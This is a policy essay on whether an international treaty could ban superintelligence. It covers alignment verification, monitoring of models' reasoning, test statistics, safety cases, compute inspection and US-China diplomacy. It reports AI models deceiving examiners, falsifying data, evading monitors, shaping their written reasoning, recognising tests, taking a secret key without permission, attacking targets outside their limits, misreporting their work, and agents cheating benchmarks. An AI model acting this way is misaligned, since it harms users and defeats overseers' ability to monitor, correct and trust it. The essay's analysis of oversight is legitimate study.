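Training compute, accuracy at predicting text, and capability tests cannot establish how close a model is to superintelligence, because nobody can mark that point on any of these scales without having seen at least one system reach it. All three measures could also fail at once if a small laboratory found a method that used little compute and did not depend on predicting text, and the resulting model hid its abilities when tested.

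A treaty that permits everything short of superintelligence would be hard to enforce, because its inspectors would have to recognise a boundary that nobody has located. They could instead enforce a limit at the edge of what developers have already built and examined, but this would stop many training runs that would have proved harmless and restrict systems that nobody considers superintelligent.

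## Whether anyone can verify that a system is aligned

A narrow treaty would permit a system above the capability threshold if someone had verified its alignment. Verification could take at least four forms, listed from strongest to weakest.

| Form | What examiners do | What an inspector could conclude from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Derive the system's behaviour from its design | It will never break the stated rule, on any input |
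| Inspection of internals | Study the calculations inside the model and the reasoning it writes out | Examiners found no sign of harmful aims where they knew how to look |
| Behavioural testing | Put the model in many situations and record what it does | It seldom misbehaves in situations like those |
| Safety case | Combine the available evidence in one argument | It is safe enough for a stated use, if the argument's assumptions hold |

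Only a proof of alignment would cover situations nobody has tested. A safety case comes last because it is only as strong as its evidence, and no developer of a leading model has such a proof to include.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some computer scientists argue that alignment can't be verified even in principle. They rely largely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Never giving a forbidden answer is one such property.

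Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI. They assume that somebody has already written a "judge", a program that correctly labels every output as acceptable or unacceptable. Even then, no verifier could decide for every possible AI whether all its outputs are acceptable. A simplified version of the proof has four steps:

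1. Suppose such a verifier exists.
2. Take any computer program and build an AI that runs it in the background. If the program ever finishes, the AI does something forbidden. Otherwise it behaves perfectly.
3. This AI is misaligned if the program finishes and aligned if it doesn't, so the verifier's answer reveals whether the program finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can work this out for every program. The verifier therefore can't exist.

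Melo and colleagues call "arbitrary" the key word in the theorem. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every AI, but a proof about a particular AI is still possible. For example, a program that answers "no" to every question will never explain how to make a bomb, and anyone can prove this by reading its one line of code.

They suggest building AI from parts that developers have already proved safe, joined only in ways that keep the proof valid. In another design, they put the judge between the model and the world. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a harmless reply instead, so everything the system sends out is acceptable. This works only if the model finishes its work. An AI agent running in a loop might never finish, so they would limit the number of steps it can take.

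The weak part of that design is the judge, because somebody would have to write a program that recognises every unacceptable output, including software whose damage appears months later. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that no general method can decide, while a sufficiently flexible system is running, whether its next action will cause harm. A developer might prove that a system never sends more than ten emails an hour, but nobody has defined "does what its developers intend" precisely enough to prove that a system does it.

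Real computers have finite memory, so an examiner could check every possible input in theory, but not in practice. A prompt of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, has around 10³⁰¹ possible versions, far more than any computer could try. Faster methods exist for some networks, but the same 2026 paper cites a proof that the general problem is NP-hard even for simple networks, which means that no known method is fast in every case. According to the paper, some restricted systems and properties may be easier to check.

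In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites itself, whether its safety will survive the next change. A second AI could supervise the first, but somebody would then have to verify the supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that examiners could in principle verify one fixed system at one moment, though the calculation might be too long to complete. The system's certificate would automatically remain valid only if the system had stopped changing.

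A treaty could accept that condition. The certificate would lapse whenever a developer changed the model, and the model would be unable to change itself. These limits would make some systems less useful without making verification impossible.

The claim that no AI system's alignment can be verified, even in principle, is therefore too strong. If the treaty covers only systems whose alignment is *impossible* to verify, a state could not use Rice's theorem to show that it covers a rival's model, because the theorem doesn't show that any particular model is unverifiable.

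### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers did not design today's leading models to be provably aligned, so examiners have to study them after training. A developer can see every number inside its model, but researchers understand only part of what the numbers do. Developers therefore rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a model is planning something forbidden, the plan may appear there.

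OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measures monitorability. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor sees only the first model's chain of thought, only its actions, or everything. OpenAI compares the monitor's answers with what the first model actually did.

Astra's chain of thought revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. When Astra reasoned at length, the difference mostly disappeared. It remained in a few tests because Astra gave reasons that looked independent for an answer that something else had influenced. A monitor with access only to Astra's actions did better than it had with Sol, but one with access to everything generally did worse.

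Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed these instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. This makes it much less safe for an inspector to assume that a model can't easily shape its written reasoning for a reader, which is part of the reason to trust that reasoning.

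OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, though it mostly observed this when it had told the model to try. In one set of tests, a sensitive monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning detected nearly every sabotage attempt. These results don't show that Astra hides things in ordinary use. But an inspector needs to know what a misaligned model could hide if it tried.

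In his November post for OpenAI, Pachocki expected current forms of alignment auditing to degrade further as models improve. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It is studying alternatives that read a model's internal activity directly.

### How much a clean test record shows

OpenAI released Astra mainly because it behaved better than Sol in tests. How much a good test record can show is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. With 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate *p* that fits this result satisfies

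(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.03 per cent, or about 300 failures in a million uses.

Most software companies would be satisfied with that. But if one failure of a superintelligence could be final, as MIRI fears, the standard would have to be far higher. If governments would accept a 1 per cent chance of such a failure in a billion uses, the failure rate would have to be below one in 100 billion. Examiners would need to run about 300 billion tests without a failure to show this.

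Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

Apollo then ran the task 20,000 more times with instructions that explained the harm false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. This puts the failure rate with that explanation below about 0.015 per cent. Without it, the observed rate was 0.17 per cent. A clean record is therefore good evidence only about the situations that examiners tested.

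OpenAI tried to make its tests resemble real use. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, replayed each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each complete it with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, Astra had taken a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. The drop of more than half is progress, but OpenAI cautions that the result is weaker evidence about use outside the company.

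Even realistic tests can miss a new kind of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited use.

### When a model recognises the test

The calculation also depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because of this evaluation awareness and the short testing period, Apollo drew no firm conclusion about Astra's alignment.

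How much this weakens the bound depends on how the model reacts. If it recognises half of the tests at random and behaves perfectly in those, 10,000 clean tests count as only 5,000, and the bound doubles to 0.06 per cent. Examiners could compensate by running more tests. But if a model misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it, the tests it fails to recognise reveal nothing either, and no number of tests would give a bound. Examiners also can't count the cases in which a model recognises a test without writing that it has.

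OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better record on the employees' tasks. Astra showed this awareness in 9.6 per cent of the tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The awareness that Astra put in writing therefore probably doesn't fully explain its improvement.

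A failed test can also be hard to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated world and checked whether it would attack software suppliers that weren't part of the exercise. Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked only because it knew the targets weren't real, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. However, other companies' models have acted outside their limits after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

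### Tests that disagree, and a model that failed

AISI's test found Astra much worse than Sol at respecting its limits, but OpenAI's own test of the same trait had given the opposite result. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest setting, and Astra never did. Relying on either test alone to enforce a treaty could have led to the wrong verdict.

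Tests can still give good grounds for rejecting a model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, and in some tests didn't accurately report what it had done.

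A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, because examiners can show others the failure. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions and reward the correct behaviour in further training. That may fix the deceptive behaviour, but a developer that retrains a model until it passes a known set of tests may only have taught it to pass those tests. Inspectors would therefore need new tests after each retraining.

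### Safety cases that depend on weakness

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers combine several in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where accidents can kill people.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has this form. It makes three main claims:

- experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, make dangerous misalignment unlikely
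- an assessment of the model found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals
- the model couldn't have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks

The third claim supports the second, since an assessment is weak evidence if the model could have manipulated it. The third claim would fail for a superintelligence, because a system better than people at nearly everything could presumably mislead its examiners. A developer would then need another reason to trust the tests, and nobody has one yet.

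Anthropic has also assessed alignment risk by comparing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the company's earlier judgement that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low" alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. This is a sensible way to assess a model that resembles one already in use, but it doesn't work for the first model that is more capable than all the others. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of the later Claude Opus 5.5 "low". Neither rating is a probability that an inspector could compare with a legal limit.

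Governments would also need to know that somebody understood the safety case. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers now write safety documents under time pressure and partly with AI, so a safety case may be coherent even though nobody has the understanding it is supposed to demonstrate. Superintelligence would require at least as much rigour and evidence as aviation, and they note that getting from everyday reliability to aviation's level takes a massive increase in both.

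### AI that does the alignment research

AI might help researchers meet a higher standard sooner. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten known faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program scored the results and rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable.

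The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150.

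This is good evidence that AI can reduce faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose faults that were widely studied and plausible in a deployed model, and set benchmarks for each. An inspector assessing a superintelligence would worry more about faults that no benchmark covers. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 monitored runs, for instance by building training data that imitated the test. A government laboratory that wanted a certificate might be tempted to cheat in the same way.

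Some researchers hope that each generation of AI could align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways this could fail. The AI might sabotage the research. It might find no solution, in which case everyone would know that the next system was unsafe. Or the research might look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, because much of alignment research is hard to define and supervise. The paper focuses on this third failure, which is also the worst for a treaty because a state could honestly certify a misaligned system, and other states using similar AI to check the work might make the same mistakes.

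### What a treaty would need

Two governments looking at the same test results would have to reach the same verdict, so the treaty's standard would need to list the behaviours to test, the highest tolerable failure rate for each, and how often a model may recognise the tests before the results stop counting. The standard should apply before a developer uses a model internally, because a dangerous system can cause harm without being released to customers. OpenAI accepts that interpreting any shared safety standard will require some judgement, and a rival state may not want to leave that judgement to the country that owns the model.

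The judge would have to be competent and trusted by both sides. AISI's work on Astra shows the value of an examiner that designs its own tests, but Beijing has no reason to accept a British verdict on an American model. A joint body might let American and Chinese examiners each write tests that the other side's developers never saw. Either group could still fail a rival's model to delay it. The treaty could reduce that risk by requiring examiners who fail a model to demonstrate a problem that the other side can reproduce. No similar demonstration can prove that a model is aligned, so examiners could argue indefinitely over a model that has failed no tests.

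Examiners would also need much better access than they have now. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could read large amounts of its chain of thought on only two of them. It had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. Giving foreign examiners that access would be harder, because a competitor could use a model's full reasoning to train its own model. Testing Astra's hacking ability could also reveal security flaws that a hostile state might use.

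One solution is a sealed computer in the developer's country. The developer would load the model, the examiners would load their secret tests, and only the scores would leave. That could work for fixed tests if both sides trusted the machine. It would suit open-ended investigation less well, because examiners often find a problem by reading what a model did and then trying something new. If developers ever built a system that could be proved aligned, a computer could check the proof without showing the model to anyone.

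### Testing only what exists

A treaty that requires verification before training is circular, because nobody can test a system that hasn't been built. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training, but such cases could draw only on the training method and earlier models. In a post for OpenAI, Pachocki asks developers to challenge each other's safety cases by the time a model is first used. By then, testing may already have put people at risk, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

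One reply is to test smaller models first. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This is useful as long as larger models behave like smaller ones, which they don't always do. Control over written reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent in Sol to 60.9 per cent in its successor, Astra, so a monitoring method that worked well on Sol could have failed on Astra.

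Developers could make each new model only slightly more capable than one that examiners had already approved. They could also test partly trained copies and stop if something looked wrong. This is probably the best way to use tests, because examiners would never have to predict far ahead from the results. But it could fail if an ability appeared suddenly, or if models learned to deceive examiners before the examiners could detect it. The examiners would then keep approving new models based on past results that were no longer evidence of alignment.

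A system designed so that its alignment can be proved would avoid this circularity, since its developers could complete the proof before switching it on. But they would need a precise definition of acceptable behaviour and a way to build a highly capable system from proven parts, and nobody has either.

The remaining reply is to build the system in isolation and test it there, perhaps in the internationally supervised project that MIRI's drafters suggest. Examiners could then study the real system. But the treaty would have to exempt that project from its ban, and the project would have to contain a system whose alignment nobody had yet verified.

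## Whether states could agree on the threshold and trust each other to keep it

Nobody can yet prove that a superintelligence would be aligned, so each government has to judge for itself how dangerous it would be to build one. A small model shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a government values winning the race to superintelligence at 1. Losing control of the system would cost it 9, and it puts the probability of that at *p*. If it races, it can expect to gain

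(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

Racing is worthwhile only while *p* is below 10 per cent. The values 1 and 9 are invented, but any other values would also produce a cut-off.

A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent expects to gain 0.5 by racing, while one that puts it at 20 per cent expects to lose 1. They may want the same things and still disagree about whether a ban would help them. They would also disagree about where the ban should start. The risk presumably rises with capability, so each would want the ban to start at the capability level where it thinks the risk reaches 10 per cent.

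Governments may also want different things, and better evidence about AI wouldn't settle that disagreement. If one valued winning at 3 instead of 1, it would race until the risk reached 25 per cent. If another put the cost of losing control at 99 because it cared about future generations, it would stop at 1 per cent.

### What the rival does

The model so far has only one government in it. An essay in Lawfare points out that coming second in the race could mean annihilation, if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered forces. Suppose, more mildly, that the loser of the race loses 1 and that two racers are equally likely to win. A loss of control costs both governments 9, whoever causes it. One government's expected results are then:

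| | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, each government does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. Neither can put much trust in the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its own. At 20 per cent, neither gains by racing alone, so each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, but would race if it didn't. Governments that agree the danger is high therefore need reassurance that the other will hold back more than they need punishments for racing.

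The table assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If competition made both sides careless and raised the risk from 20 per cent to more than 29 per cent, a government would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Inspection changes the result at low risk. Suppose other states discover a secret project in time with probability *d*, and then impose sanctions that cost the cheat 1. At a risk of 5 per cent, a cheat can expect to gain

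0.5 × (1 − d) − d = 0.5 − 1.5d,

which is negative once *d* exceeds one third. A government that put the risk at only 1 per cent would be harder to deter, because cheating would pay until the chance of discovery reached 47 per cent. Inspectors don't have to be perfect in either case, as long as the penalty is real.

### A limit that nobody could measure exactly

Governments have kept to a limit of this kind before. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither side could measure the size of the other's tests exactly.

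American scientists estimated the size, or yield, of a Soviet test from the seismic waves that reached instruments abroad. The magnitude of the waves rises with the logarithm of the yield:

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield).

The value of *a* depends on the rock. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. If the difference was 0.35 magnitude units, near the middle of the usual estimates, an analyst who used the Nevada value would have mistaken a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons for one of about 440 kilotons.

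Scientists knew about this error but disagreed about its size. Even with a correction, American officials treated their estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, so a test that seemed to be 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. The Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists thought the same evidence was consistent with compliance.

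The negotiators had expected trouble, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, so that each side could work out the right value of *a* for the other's sites. But they would exchange these only on ratification, and the United States put off ratifying, partly because it doubted it could verify the limit. Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime.

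In a joint trial in August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The teams used seismometers and a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

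The United States and China could copy the joint experiment before agreeing on any limit for AI. Each could train a modest model while the other's scientists recorded the chips' activity, the power use and the test scores. The developer would then reveal the true figures, and both sides would learn how far off an outsider's estimate could be. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also looks to historical examples of rivals cooperating, but warns that such cooperation has risks. The obvious risk here is that each side would learn how the other trains its models.

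The differences between limiting nuclear tests and limiting AI matter more than the similarities. A 170-kiloton test did hardly more harm than one at the 150-kiloton limit, so both governments could safely overlook it. If a superintelligence might kill everyone, a treaty can't allow one or two slight breaches a year unless it sets its limit well below the dangerous level. Seismologists also measured a test after it had happened, whereas an AI inspector needs to detect a breach before training ends.

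A kiloton is also always the same amount of energy, while a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. Only governments tested nuclear weapons, but many companies train models. China alone has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). And seismometers around the world can detect a large underground explosion, even if the government responsible wants to keep it secret.

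### What outsiders can check

Training a model doesn't shake the ground, but it does take chips and power. At the speed MIRI assumes for H100 chips, and allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling, a developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need roughly this much hardware:

| Size of the training run | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 120 | 0.16 megawatts |
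| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,200 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,000 | 16 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 120,000 | 160 megawatts |

A site that draws 160 megawatts needs a large electricity connection and rows of cooling equipment, which a satellite can photograph, but one that draws 0.16 megawatts could fit on one floor of an office building. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so these runs will become easier to hide.

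Inspectors could work from the chips towards the people who use them:

1. Chip manufacturers report what they sell, and buyers declare where they keep it.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and count the chips.
3. They check what the chips have been doing, for instance by repeating a randomly chosen part of the declared work to see whether the results match.
4. They question the staff.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends placing inspectors alongside employees in laboratories and data centres, as regulators already do in nuclear power plants and banks. It compares hiding a training run from these inspectors to taking off from an airport without the controllers noticing.

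Random checks are powerful because a large run takes up so much computing time. Suppose a developer secretly uses 2 per cent of a declared data centre's chip-hours for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 150 chip-hours chosen at random, the chance that they miss the run every time is

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so they have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. This assumes that the developer can't tamper with the records and that inspectors recognise the run when they see it.

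The weakest part of the plan is locating all the chips. American sales records can't cover chips made in Chinese factories. Washington tightened its export controls again in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, which may be adding to the supply of Chinese-made chips. Trump accepts that the Chinese will "make them themselves" if the United States doesn't sell them chips, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. For a complete count, the United States would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and Beijing would presumably ask for access to the factories that supply Nvidia.

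Algorithms are much harder to track than chips, because a researcher can test a better training method on so few chips that nobody would have to declare them. MIRI's draft agreement would provide for interviews with researchers, but they may not speak freely about their government's secrets. A sudden stop in publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. That clue would be less useful now because the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

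### Whether a narrow treaty is harder to check

The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was about how large Soviet nuclear tests were, not whether they had taken place. A complete test ban would have avoided that dispute, since any nuclear explosion would have been a breach, but seismologists would have had to distinguish much smaller explosions from earthquakes and mining blasts.

States negotiating an AI treaty face the same choice. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors may have to find a secret training run on 120 chips, but once they have measured its size, they know it is unlawful. Under a narrow treaty, the runs most likely to produce a superintelligence would probably take place in enormous data centres that everyone knows about. Inspectors would find it hard to tell whether the model being trained was a forbidden superintelligence or a lawful model slightly less capable, because both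 would use the same chips, the same kinds of calculation and perhaps much of the same text.

This greatly weakens random checks. Suppose an inspector who looks at part of a forbidden run recognises it only one time in ten. Inspectors would then need about 1,500 checks instead of 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the run in the earlier example. If they also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of lawful work, those checks would produce about 15 false alarms, and a rival might treat each one as an excuse for spying.

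A narrow treaty also leaves states more hardware that they could use to break it. A state lawfully running a million H100s could use them all for a single run and complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. Other states would have those 12 days to notice, agree on what they had seen and respond. The same run would pass MIRI's cap in about 17 minutes, after which an inspector would know it was a breach.

States could combine a narrow prohibition with broad inspection, so that foreign inspectors could examine every large run but would stop very few. This is probably the only way a narrow treaty could work. It would also make the treaty less appealing, because governments would be opening their most valuable commercial and military projects to rivals for a ban that might not apply for years. Lord Browne's argument that no state has an interest in an uncontrollable technology is a good reason to accept the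 prohibition, but it doesn't show that states would accept the inspectors.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither has said publicly that they are discussing a limit on capability. After their leaders' summit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that neither government has said what would count as serious. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

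Specialists interviewed by VOA expected the two governments to look for a threshold for reporting accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into computers in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the channel would deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Governments could agree on such a rule much more easily than on a definition of superintelligence, because both sides could see that a hospital had closed.

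Before either government can warn the other, Triolo added, it must make its own companies report incidents. China may find that easier because it already requires developers to register and test many models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, points out. The White House's main agreement with American companies is its voluntary accord of September. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the accord. It also gives Beijing nothing to inspect, so it can't replace a treaty. It could help prepare for one if the auditors' reports became the basis for warning other governments.

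Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described broader aims in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping.

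The two presidents met there on 19 November, for the third time that year. Chinese state media reported that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent told CNBC that they also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

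Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them. China promised more cooperation on AI in its own account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

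It isn't clear whether a session of the dialogue took place in Shenzhen. The presidents evidently discussed AI, but neither government appears to have announced one or mentioned a capability threshold. A text might still follow, since Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. For now, "joint guardrails" could mean anything from a shared telephone line to a limit on training.

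### What each government might accept

On the day he met Xi, Trump had told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). This doesn't necessarily contradict his remark about guardrails, because he may object to an international regulator but be willing to make a deal with one rival. The limit on nuclear tests also began as a deal between rivals.

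Trump may not be able to deliver a binding treaty. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research thinks this has left him less room to keep his promises, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Some Democrats want stricter limits than he does. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. But a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which would have to include Republicans.

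Chinese official publications now describe the danger much as Miotti might. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The government's AI safety framework had warned in September that AI's development was beginning to accelerate itself and might escape human control.

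Neither amounts to support for a ban. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slower development, and some readers take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy. An earlier commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026), called loss of control a real risk after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It recommended clear limits on what AI agents may decide and records of what they do. But it rejected refusing to develop AI, and opposed any country putting its own security above that of others.

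That last point probably refers to American export controls, and it shows why China might reject an American proposal for a threshold. Many Chinese officials see calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. A limit set just above the best American models would protect the United States' lead by stopping China from overtaking it. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that American companies describe. In the model's terms, the Chinese government may assign a lower probability to losing control and a higher value to catching up, and both would make it more willing to race.

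Chinese opinion isn't uniform, though. The AI scientist Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026), the party's newspaper, that it would be better to slow down a little and build solid foundations for safety than to rush into irreversible danger. He said a country might build the first superintelligence without international help but could not make it safe for everyone that way. He wants an international body with the power to act. He also doubts that the usual method of aligning models, in which people rate their answers, would work on a superintelligence.

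Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, opposes slowing AI in general. He told a forum in Hong Kong that restrictions should fall only on systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals (sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, citing the South China Morning Post). His proposal is close to a narrow treaty, and closer still to Miotti's definition of superintelligence as something nobody can control. It doesn't require comparing systems with human intelligence, but inspectors would still have to determine which systems might change their goals, and a company could deny that its own system would.

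So the two governments might agree on a principle, such as keeping AI under human control, much sooner than on a numerical threshold. Liu Chong's graded response levels would let them start with the easier steps, but the governments are furthest from agreeing on the danger at the top of the scale.

### Deterrence without a treaty

If governments can't agree, they might still restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return.

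Suppose one country's spies find that a rival is about to build an AI that would let it dominate everyone else. The country could sabotage the training run through an insider or a cyberattack. If that failed, it could bomb the data centre. The rival knows this, so it doesn't try to build the AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large, fragile targets. They suggest that states make this deterrence more stable by telling rivals in advance what would provoke an attack, and by building data centres far from cities.

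Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement. It might also work where a treaty is weakest, because a state can attack a project without first proving to a court or council that it is unlawful. In the earlier model, a government that put the risk of losing control at 5 per cent would give up racing alone if it thought rivals had more than a one in three chance of stopping and punishing it.

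The main objection is that a government would have to recognise the threshold without the inspectors a treaty would provide. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM it must attack first, based on evidence about a model that may not have finished training. If it waits too long, it may be helpless, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary product. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi observes that a country that feared it would soon be too late might consider preventive action, up to outright war.

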